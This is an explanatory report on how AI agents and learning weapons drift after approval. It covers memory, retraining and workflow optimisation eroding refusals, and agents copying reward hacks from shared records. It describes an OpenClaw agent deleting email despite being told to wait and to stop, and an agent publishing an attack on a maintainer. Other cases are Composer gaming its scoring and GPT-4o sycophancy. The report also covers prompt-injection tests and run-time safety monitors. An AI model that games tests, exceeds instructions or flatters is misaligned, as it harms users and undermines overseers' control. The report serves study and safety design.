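### The sudden change near round 60

Shao and colleagues also let an agent build up its own memory. They used Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, for both a service agent and the customers who wrote to it. Over 100 rounds of conversation, the agent saved the score and comments it received after each round. Every ten rounds, the researchers asked the agent ten test questions.

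The agent's answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had refunded a customer with an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A habit like this can reinforce itself, because each refund that pleases a customer adds another record favouring refunds.

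This result is closer to real use than the 40 cases are, because the agent wrote its own history. But it comes from only one run, and another might collapse at round 20 or never. The test also has only ten questions, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points.

The customers' scores were artificial too. Shao and colleagues print scoring instructions under which a model gives high marks only if the agent lies about a product to make a sale. Those instructions don't fit a rating for a refund, so this run may have used different ones. Real customers would probably reward a wider range of behaviour, including honest explanations. The experiment is good evidence that one rewarded mistake can change an agent abruptly, which matters to anyone deciding how often to test, but it is weak evidence of how common such changes are.

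### Models that retrained themselves

Safety declined more gradually with retraining. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after they trained with Absolute-Zero on coding problems they had generated themselves. On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. In the two models that specialised in code, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. The team also retrained two of the smaller models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety drifted downwards over the run.

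The coding problems contained nothing harmful, so the models had no bad examples to copy. To look for another cause, Shao and colleagues trained one of the code models directly on the problems it had solved, without the usual trial and error. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under the original method. They think the pressure to improve at a task may be enough to weaken safety training. They call this test preliminary, and it covers only one model.

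SEAgent, the agent that operates a computer, showed a similar decline. Before retraining, it refused to put a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers. Afterwards, it opened an image editor and began the task. In a set of 140 risky tasks, it completed something unsafe in 39.5% of them before retraining and 55.3% afterwards. On phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

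SEAgent had also become much better at using software. For instance, its success rate on tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Some of the extra unsafe actions may therefore be ones it previously lacked the skill to complete. Greater skill can't be the whole explanation, because a separate measure of whether the agent intended to do something unsafe also got worse in most categories.

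The retraining experiments are the closest of these to the patrol drone, whose overnight program also changes its parameters, but the comparison is loose. Developers usually wait until late in a language model's training to teach it to refuse requests, and later training can apparently undo some of that. An image recogniser never learned to refuse anything, but it could become less accurate on objects that its recent footage rarely shows, such as covered trailers. None of these studies tested a weapon, so they give a reason to test weapons that learn for this kind of loss but don't estimate how large it would be.

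### A harmless-looking extra step

The workflow experiment is the clearest example of a change that an inspector could read in full and still approve. Shao and colleagues began with a one-step workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. AFlow, the program that redesigns workflows, then searched for 20 rounds for versions that scored better on ordinary programming problems. The best version, which had the model write three separate answers and then choose among them, raised the score from 81.6% to 93.3%.

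On the requests for malicious software, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In one case, the final step selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to, because the first answer was more detailed. The preference for detail is useful for ordinary programming, but the workflow included no instruction to apply it only there.

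A rough calculation shows why a step like this can do so much damage. Suppose that each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, that the three attempts are independent, and that the final step always prefers an answer with code to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do, and the chance of that is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that the team measured. The match may be partly luck, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. But under these assumptions the agent becomes less safe even though the model behaves exactly as it did before.

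This experiment is of limited use to an approver because the original workflow already complied with more than half of the requests for malware. No careful manager would have approved it for work in which such requests were likely. It would be useful to test whether the same extra step does as much harm to a model that almost always refuses. If a model refused 99% of the time and its attempts were independent, it would still refuse on all three attempts about 97% of the time.

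### Tools carried into the wrong job

Shao and colleagues tested stored tools with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool that unpacks an archive. It then has to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file designed to overwrite something important on the computer. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the stored tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

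In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from a company's customer data. It later used the same tool on medical records. The tool again worked as designed, but it left in ages and postal codes, which can help someone identify a patient.

Liu and colleagues repeated the 25 pairs on their newer models and found unsafe outcomes in 24% to 56% of cases. They report a rate of zero before the agents could store tools, but that rate is zero by definition because they counted only cases in which an agent reused a stored tool. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake. These tests therefore show that agents reuse tools carelessly, but not whether storing tools makes them less safe than writing new code for each task.

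The results for tools built from strangers' code also don't show whether learning weakens safe behaviour. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. That is alarming for anyone who plans to let an agent collect its own tools, but the models had not learned anything yet, so the figure measures how careful they were to begin with.

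### Good habits that stop paying

An agent can also lose a habit that its developers deliberately trained into it. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 points for answering directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 points on a hard one.

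On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, it nets 1.0 point without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points, since 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the extra deduction for using the tool. A model that has just seen several easy problems has evidence that the tool lowers its score on easy problems, but no evidence about whether it helps on hard ones.

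One of the trained models used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at the start. After five easy problems, it used the tool on only 17.2%, and its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without the special training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. Skipping a tool is hardly dangerous in itself, but the shop's agent could similarly start checking orders less often after a long run of honest customers.

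In another of their experiments, the outcome depended on early luck. After training that discouraged collusion, eight agents chose over three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding was profitable on average only if the chance of success was above one half.

When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early attempts worked and others joined in. In one run that needed four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and it often almost disappeared. The agents learned from experience in both cases, but in the second they learned to follow the rule.

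Trained agents also did much better in a bargaining game where each agent had instructions to push a value up or down. They mostly kept to their roles for all six rounds, while the untrained version of the same model and GPT-4.1-mini drifted from theirs. These experiments used small models in invented games, so they are more useful for showing how good habits can erode than for predicting how fast a current commercial agent would lose them.

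### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several agents read the same record, one agent's bad habit can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. They were instructed to report such faults and not to write code just to satisfy the test.

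Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. They cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6-terra. All of these models were frozen, and only the text they were given had changed.

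Agents seem to copy a recorded cheat partly because it was accepted. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68% when they were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also contains working code that passes an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why most agents copied the cheat even after the reversal.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

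The results on persistence are more reassuring. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time, and the difference from 32% could be due to chance. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

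So written notes may pass on much less of a bad habit than a full conversation does. The refund cases seem to conflict with this, because six short records were enough to mislead most models. The difference may be that those records came with scores and offered an action the agent could repeat in any conversation, whereas a cheat written for one programming problem is little help with another.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better at measuring how cheating spreads than how often it starts. In one experiment without a planted cheat, a third of the agents still cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Their instructions had mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

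### Agents that stayed safe or became safer

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's tests. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it evidently understood the problem and chose not to exploit it. This result and Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect result on the 40 memory cases suggest that a model can read a misleading record without following it.

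A model that does well on one test can still behave unsafely in others. The same Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less safe in every test that Zhao and colleagues ran, and it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases in Liu and colleagues' study. Vaid also mentions another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An approver would need to test the particular agent on the kind of experience it will collect.

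Some agents resisted attacks better after editing their own instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to edit the file that held their core instructions. The team then tested four models on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions, first with the original file and then with one that an agent had edited. With the edited file, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 7 to 4 for another, and by one for each of the other two.

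The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, the subject of 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site. The test was small, and all four models used a file that one of them had written, so the other three had not learned anything themselves. Still, it suggests that the direction of change depends on what an agent accumulates. Notes on finishing tasks push it towards action, while warnings about scams can make it more careful.

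In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their system, EVOLVE, which writes small programs that check an agent's planned actions for danger, then stores and improves the programs as it encounters new risks. It detected unsafe behaviour better than four existing defences in every comparison they ran.

Accumulation explains only a little of EVOLVE's success. The main score, F1, combines how many dangers a system catches with how few false alarms it raises, and a perfect system scores 1. On one test, EVOLVE scored 0.91, compared with 0.89 when it could no longer combine new checks with stored ones and 0.64 when limited to a fixed list of risk types. Most of the benefit therefore came from working out the particular risks of each task, which an agent could also do without a growing memory.

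### How well the remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the retrained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples. They told the agent with a memory that its notes were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. In the workflow, they gave the final step an instruction to avoid unsafe answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After the change | With the remedy |
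|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra training recovered about 70% of the lost safety, but the loss was small. The other two remedies recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. The reminder about memory is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead and the agent solved just as many software problems with it. It also reduced the average rate of unsafe answers in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

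Reminders had uneven effects on newer models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one reminder stopped all of GPT-5.2's unsafe answers to the sales questions but none of those to the service questions. A warning about malicious code cut the share of bad projects that Gemini 3 Pro accepted from 95% to under 3%, while Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller model from ByteDance, still accepted 89%. A company that switches models can't assume that an instruction that worked on the old one will work on the new one.

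Shao and colleagues recommended scanning each new tool before the agent stores it, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues have since tried something similar on the safety-check programs that EVOLVE writes. At first, more than 20% of these programs had security flaws of their own. After an automatic audit and repair, the share of flawed programs in one group fell from 44.8% to 8.2%. A model judged whether the programs had flaws, so the true figures may differ.

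Another remedy is to add records of the agent refusing harmful requests to its memory. When Zhao and colleagues did this, it largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. Similarly, if a shop filled its agent's notes with rejected refunds, the agent might refuse refunds to customers with broken goods.

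The timing of warnings made a large difference in Vaid's experiments. When the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, one warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code stayed in the record, where agents could copy it. Vaid did not test whether deleting it would help. Still, if the shop's manager finds a note that links refunds with good ratings, deleting it seems safer than adding a comment that it is wrong.

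## What changes in fielded weapons and deployed agents

The patrol drone that retrains itself overnight is hypothetical. In the closest real cases, developers in Ukraine retrain target-recognition models on computers away from the front and then install the new versions on the drones. The online shop's agent is much closer to products that people already use. Some agents write their own notes and edit their own instructions, and one company retrains a model on its customers' activity several times a day.

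### How drones get new recognition software

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveyed 381 military systems at a time when machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Engineers struggled to work out what a neural network had learned, and unless they froze its learning before use, it might learn something nobody intended. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted that armies would field machine learning soon without better ways to verify it, especially in systems that learn in use.

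Armies have since fielded many machine learning systems without solving that last problem, because a frozen model avoids it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips inside a drone. As Russian forces change their camouflage and decoys, the companies collect new footage, retrain the models and send out updates.

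More than 70 AI systems are in use with Ukrainian forces, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. Developers can train their models on 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video, and the military keeps adding more. A human operator makes the final decision on each target. A drone can then follow that target by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

CSIS attributes the higher hit rate of Ukraine's AI-equipped drones to autonomous navigation, which raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine made hits three or four times as likely by retraining public AI models on combat data and putting them on drones. It is easy to give retraining too much credit for this gain, because a drone that can fly the last stretch without a radio link would do much better even if nobody retrained its recogniser.

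It is hard to establish how often a particular drone gets a new version, and the interval probably varies a lot among the more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. New footage can arrive every day, but it doesn't change a drone until a company has trained on it and someone has installed the result. McKee and Colclough wrote for the Lieber Institute that armies sometimes need updates within hours, but they gave no measurement of how often updates happen.

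These changes are updates, since people decide to install them, but they can still make a weapon worse. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a model repeatedly tuned for one place may fit that place too closely and lose accuracy elsewhere, even in environments that were in its original training data. A recogniser that developers had tuned all winter on snowy fields might do badly in a town in summer, and further tests on snowy fields would not reveal the problem.

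### Whether any fielded weapon learns to choose targets

None of these accounts describes a fielded weapon that learns which targets to select while it is in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, 14 of them deployed. The drift they describe in such systems is a decline in performance over time, which can happen to a frozen model as its surroundings change. They also criticise definitions of autonomous weapons that, like China's, require a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations. They argue that such definitions exclude most systems that armies have deployed or soon will.

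UNIDIR's *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023) listed systems that learn and adapt among the near-future capabilities of military AI, but cautioned that armies would not necessarily adopt everything feasible. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that machine learning is easier to put on drones when developers train it for narrow, predictable tasks, such as locking on to a target.

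This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because armies keep such details secret. Even in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen struggled to verify information about many of the systems they surveyed. Learning in use would be particularly easy to hide, since a drone that learns looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't.

There are also practical reasons to expect little learning on the drones themselves so far. Many of Ukraine's small drones destroy themselves when they hit something, so they have no later mission on which to use what they learned. Their cheap chips can run a small model but could not easily retrain one. A drone also rarely gets feedback on whether it identified a target correctly. Someone has to look at the footage and label the vehicle as a tank or a tractor, which is easier to do in an office with footage from many drones.

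Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. CSIS notes that drones that can fly a whole mission and land by themselves are reusable, and chips keep improving. If mainly cost and convenience have kept weapons from learning in use, armies may change their practice quickly once such learning becomes cheaper and easier.

### Bombs, jammers and trackers that adapt

Some military equipment adjusts itself in operation, though not in how it chooses what to attack. American engineers have flight-tested adaptive autopilots on JDAM guided bombs. An autopilot needs a figure for how sharply the bomb turns when a fin moves, which varies with the bomb's speed, height and shape. Ordinary autopilots use figures that engineers calculated beforehand, while an adaptive one corrects the figure as the bomb falls by comparing the predicted and actual turns.

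Suppose the autopilot's initial estimate is that each degree of fin movement turns the bomb by 2 units. To turn by 8 units, it moves the fin by 4 degrees. If the bomb is turning by only 1.6 units per degree, the autopilot lowers its estimate and moves the fin by 5 degrees instead (8 / 1.6 = 5). Designers usually add a correction of limited size to a conventional autopilot, so that a bad sensor reading cannot throw the bomb far off course. As with the gun that learns how far to aim ahead, testers can try both extremes. The target does not change, and whatever the autopilot has learned is lost on impact.

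Electronic warfare allows systems more freedom to adapt. An aircraft traditionally jams an enemy radar by looking up the radar's signal in a library and sending the countermeasure that engineers prepared for it. That fails against a radar that isn't in the library. In 2012, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, which aimed to let aircraft work out a response to an unfamiliar radar in flight. A system like this can observe how the radar reacts to a jamming signal and adjust the next one.

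The transmitter's power and frequency range limit what such a jammer can do. If it learns the wrong lesson, the aircraft's own crew will probably suffer most, although jamming could also disrupt civilian equipment nearby. It is difficult to tell from public information how much of this work has reached front-line aircraft.

The boundary between steering and choosing a target can blur when a drone follows a moving vehicle. A truck looks different from 100 metres than from a kilometre, so many tracking programs keep a small picture of the target and blend in a little of each new video frame:

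T′ = (1 − α)T + αF

Here T is the stored picture, F is the latest view of the target, and α is the share of T taken from the new frame at each update. With α at 2% and 30 frames a second, the original picture makes up only 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, of the stored one after ten seconds. If another car partly hides the truck, the tracker may gradually shift to the car. The drone then hits the car, even though the operator chose the truck and no recogniser has learned anything new about trucks.

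This kind of adaptation affects one target for a few seconds, so an army can test it much more thoroughly than a recogniser that learns for months. Engineers could also make the drone break off its attack if the stored picture has changed too much or too suddenly. It would still be a mistake to exempt every adaptive function from review just because it only helps the weapon steer.

### Models that retrain on their users' work

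Cursor, a programming software company, has gone much further with learning from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which can be accepted with a single key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained how the company retrains the model on what users accept and reject. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing each version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. They wrote that most other providers released a new model every few months.

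In a simplified version of their scoring, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from dropping suggestions they would have rejected.

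The method requires frequent releases because the calculation that improves the model is valid only for data that the current version produced. Once engineers change the model, they need users to try the new version before they can take the next step. Release is therefore part of training, whereas most products are released after training.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a more capable model that writes and edits code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from user activity into scores, uses these to adjust the model's parameters, and tests whether anything important has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

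Composer falls between an update and learning in use. Each version is frozen while it serves users, and the company controls its release. But the changes come from the model's own experience, and nobody could closely examine 33 new versions a week. Composer resembles the patrol drone's overnight program with a nightly test added, except that each new version goes to many users at once.

Composer also picked up two bad habits, one of which involved the tool calls it makes to do things like read a file. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

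The other habit was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's score depended on the quality of its edits, and it lost no points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with live users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code will object. That seems right for broken tool calls but less convincing for the questions, since a programmer who gets one sensible question has little reason to complain. The problem was visible only in statistics covering many conversations, which Cursor had but an individual customer would not.

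### Agents that keep notes and edit their instructions

An agent can also change without retraining. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, became popular in early 2026 partly because of its memory. According to codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, the agent writes important information to text files, including one for each day, and the program loads them into later sessions. The agent can add a note whenever it is running, without waiting for a software release, and the note can affect its behaviour the next time it starts.

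OpenClaw also has a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and rules. The default version includes an instruction for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The agent therefore has standing permission to replace the first version, even if the owner approved it.

Other tools keep fixed instructions apart from the conversation. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can put them in a file called CLAUDE.md. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) explains that the agent rereads this file at the start of each session, so the instructions survive when the agent loses earlier parts of a conversation.

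### The inbox that was too large

That difference mattered to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway. She wrote in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

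A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long for it, the program replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction got lost in the process. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits the description in *Context Loss and How to Prevent It*, where instructions from early in a conversation are the most likely to disappear.

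It doesn't explain everything, because her screenshot shows that she several times told the agent to stop, over about two minutes, and those were her most recent messages. The agent may not have read them while it was running a series of commands. If so, there were two failures, and keeping her first instruction in a permanent file would have prevented only one of them.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. But the test inbox was small. If a context window holds 150,000 words and an average email takes up 300, about 500 emails would fill it. An agent could then handle an inbox of 50 emails every day for a month, in a fresh session each time, without ever compacting its context. A person who approves an agent after a trial like that has not tested what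 happens to their instructions when the window fills up.

The agent had lost a restriction rather than learned a bad habit, but it still behaved differently from the system she had tested.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Another OpenClaw case from the same month may involve a self-edited file, although nobody has proved it. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

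The agent's anonymous operator later came forward in a blog post that included the agent's SOUL.md file, which Shambaugh copied in full in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they supervised the agent mostly with replies of five to ten words.

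Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it. Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who made its instructions so combative. Some lines have misspellings that suggest a human author, and others read like AI writing. The operator did not know when two of the most relevant lines, on not standing down and on free speech, were added to the file.

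The agent had also been active on Moltbook, the site from the experiment described earlier, where it might have picked up some of its tone. In that experiment, edited instructions mostly made agents harder to attack. One anecdote can't overturn that result, but an agent might get better at resisting hidden instructions while becoming less civil to strangers.

Model changes make the case even harder to explain. The operator switched the agent between models from several companies, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. A new model might have acted more aggressively on the same file.

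A dated copy of the file after every edit would have answered much of this. The file required the agent to tell its user about any change to it, but the agent could edit that rule too. The operator seems to have paid little attention in any case. The operator took six days after the attack to come forward, and the agent kept running in the meantime.

### Safeguards that weaken during a conversation

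Accumulated text can also affect an agent that has no memory between conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly direct a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

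This admission is credible because the provider made it about its own product, but it doesn't include a rate. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The company had chosen the set because failures were likely, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually.

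The model's parameters do not change during such a conversation, and a new conversation starts without the old messages, so this drift is easier to undo than a bad note in a memory file. The drift can still do serious harm within one conversation, and a company that tests a model only with short exchanges will miss it.

### When the provider changes the model

An assistant can change suddenly because its developer updates it, not only because of its own experience. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's general instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

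People had reviewed this update and decided to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automatic tests looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Its behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The cause was partly the same as in the shop's refund problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and people often reward an assistant for agreeing with them. The company thinks the added ratings weakened another part of the scoring that had limited flattery. It also found that a user's stored memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

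Users may find it hard to tell whether a change in the assistant came from the provider or from stored notes. The simplest check is to run the same questions with the memory switched off. If the assistant still flatters, the notes are not the main cause. OpenAI could undo its own change by restoring one earlier version for everyone, but someone has to find and remove a bad note from each agent that wrote one.

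### Why agents change more than weapons

Companies can let agents learn from live use because feedback is plentiful and most mistakes do little harm. Cursor's Tab handled 400 million requests a day, or about 5 million every 18 minutes. Ukraine's battlefield dataset contains 5 million labelled video frames in total. Requests and frames aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale is large. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion in a second, and that rejection helps train the next version. An army cannot test slightly different versions of a target recogniser in real villages and learn from attacks on the wrong vehicles.

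For the weapons in this evidence, the pressing question is whether anyone properly reviews each retrained version before it is installed on a drone. A rule against learning in use would change little about how Ukraine's drones work today, provided it allowed frequent updates. The same rule would prohibit much of what makes OpenClaw useful. An OpenClaw agent may differ from the approved version by the end of its first day.

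The division may not last, because armies are also adopting language models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues discuss Defense Llama, a language model for military planning that its developer had demonstrated by 2024, and warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect. A planning assistant that kept notes from one operation to the next could change like the shop's agent. Because the assistant would not select targets itself, a review limited to weapons might miss it, even if commanders relied on its advice to decide where to send the drones.

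## Whether limits set in advance can hold

Nobody can closely review every version of a system that changes daily, so an approver may instead limit what any version can do. A run-time limit uses a separate mechanism to check the system's actions as it operates and block or replace any that would cross a set boundary. Whether the limit holds depends mainly on what that mechanism has to measure.

### A simple monitor over a complex system

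In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS needs data on the aircraft's motion and the terrain, but it doesn't need a model of how the pilot makes decisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same method works when software flies the aircraft, and that engineers can change this software without verifying the safety mechanism again. An approver could therefore check the mechanism once and let the patrol drone keep learning every night.

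One common design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. It has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex controller, here a learning system, proposes actions, but the decision module determines whether they take effect.

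Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the switching condition formally. In slightly simplified notation, U is the set of unsafe states, such as those in which a rover has hit a wall. B is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the rover safe. If the rover is in state s, the learning controller proposes action a, the fallback would choose b(s), and next(s, a) is the state one step later. B must meet two conditions:

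B ∩ U = ∅

s ∈ B ⇒ next(s, b(s)) ∈ B

The module switches to the fallback whenever

next(s, a) ∉ B

The first condition keeps unsafe states out of B, and the second ensures that the fallback never takes the rover out of B. The fallback replaces any action that would take the rover outside B, so a rover that starts in B stays there. This proof doesn't depend on how the learning controller chose a, so it holds whatever the controller has learned.

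B leaves out some states that look safe. A rover two metres from a wall has not crashed, but it may be going too fast to stop. At speed v and with maximum braking d, it needs a distance of v²/(2d) to stop. If it is moving at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, that distance is 4 metres. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the rover covers another 0.4 metres between checks, so it has to start braking 4.4 metres from the wall.

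Phan and colleagues kept the monitor and fallback fixed but let the learning controller, a neural network, retrain while the fallback was in charge. They also compared two ways of training networks to balance a pendulum. One replaced each dangerous action with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement, while the other penalised the dangerous action. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, networks trained the first way proposed a dangerous action every time, and those trained the second way never did. A system that behaves well behind a limit can therefore be dangerous without it. An army should record how often the limit intervenes, even if nothing goes wrong.

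### Shields computed from a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a limit, called a shield, that a computer works out from a written rule and a model of the system's surroundings. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so without a limit the system might have to cause an accident to learn to avoid one. The shield lets an action through if the system can still keep the rule afterward, under any behavior of the surroundings that the model includes. Otherwise it replaces the action with one that meets this condition.

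One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres could enter before it can close again, so the shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The learner can still look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

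The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, 9 litres could enter a tank holding 93, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed. The limit would have failed because of a change in the surroundings rather than anything the system had learned.

### What an army can bound on the patrol drone

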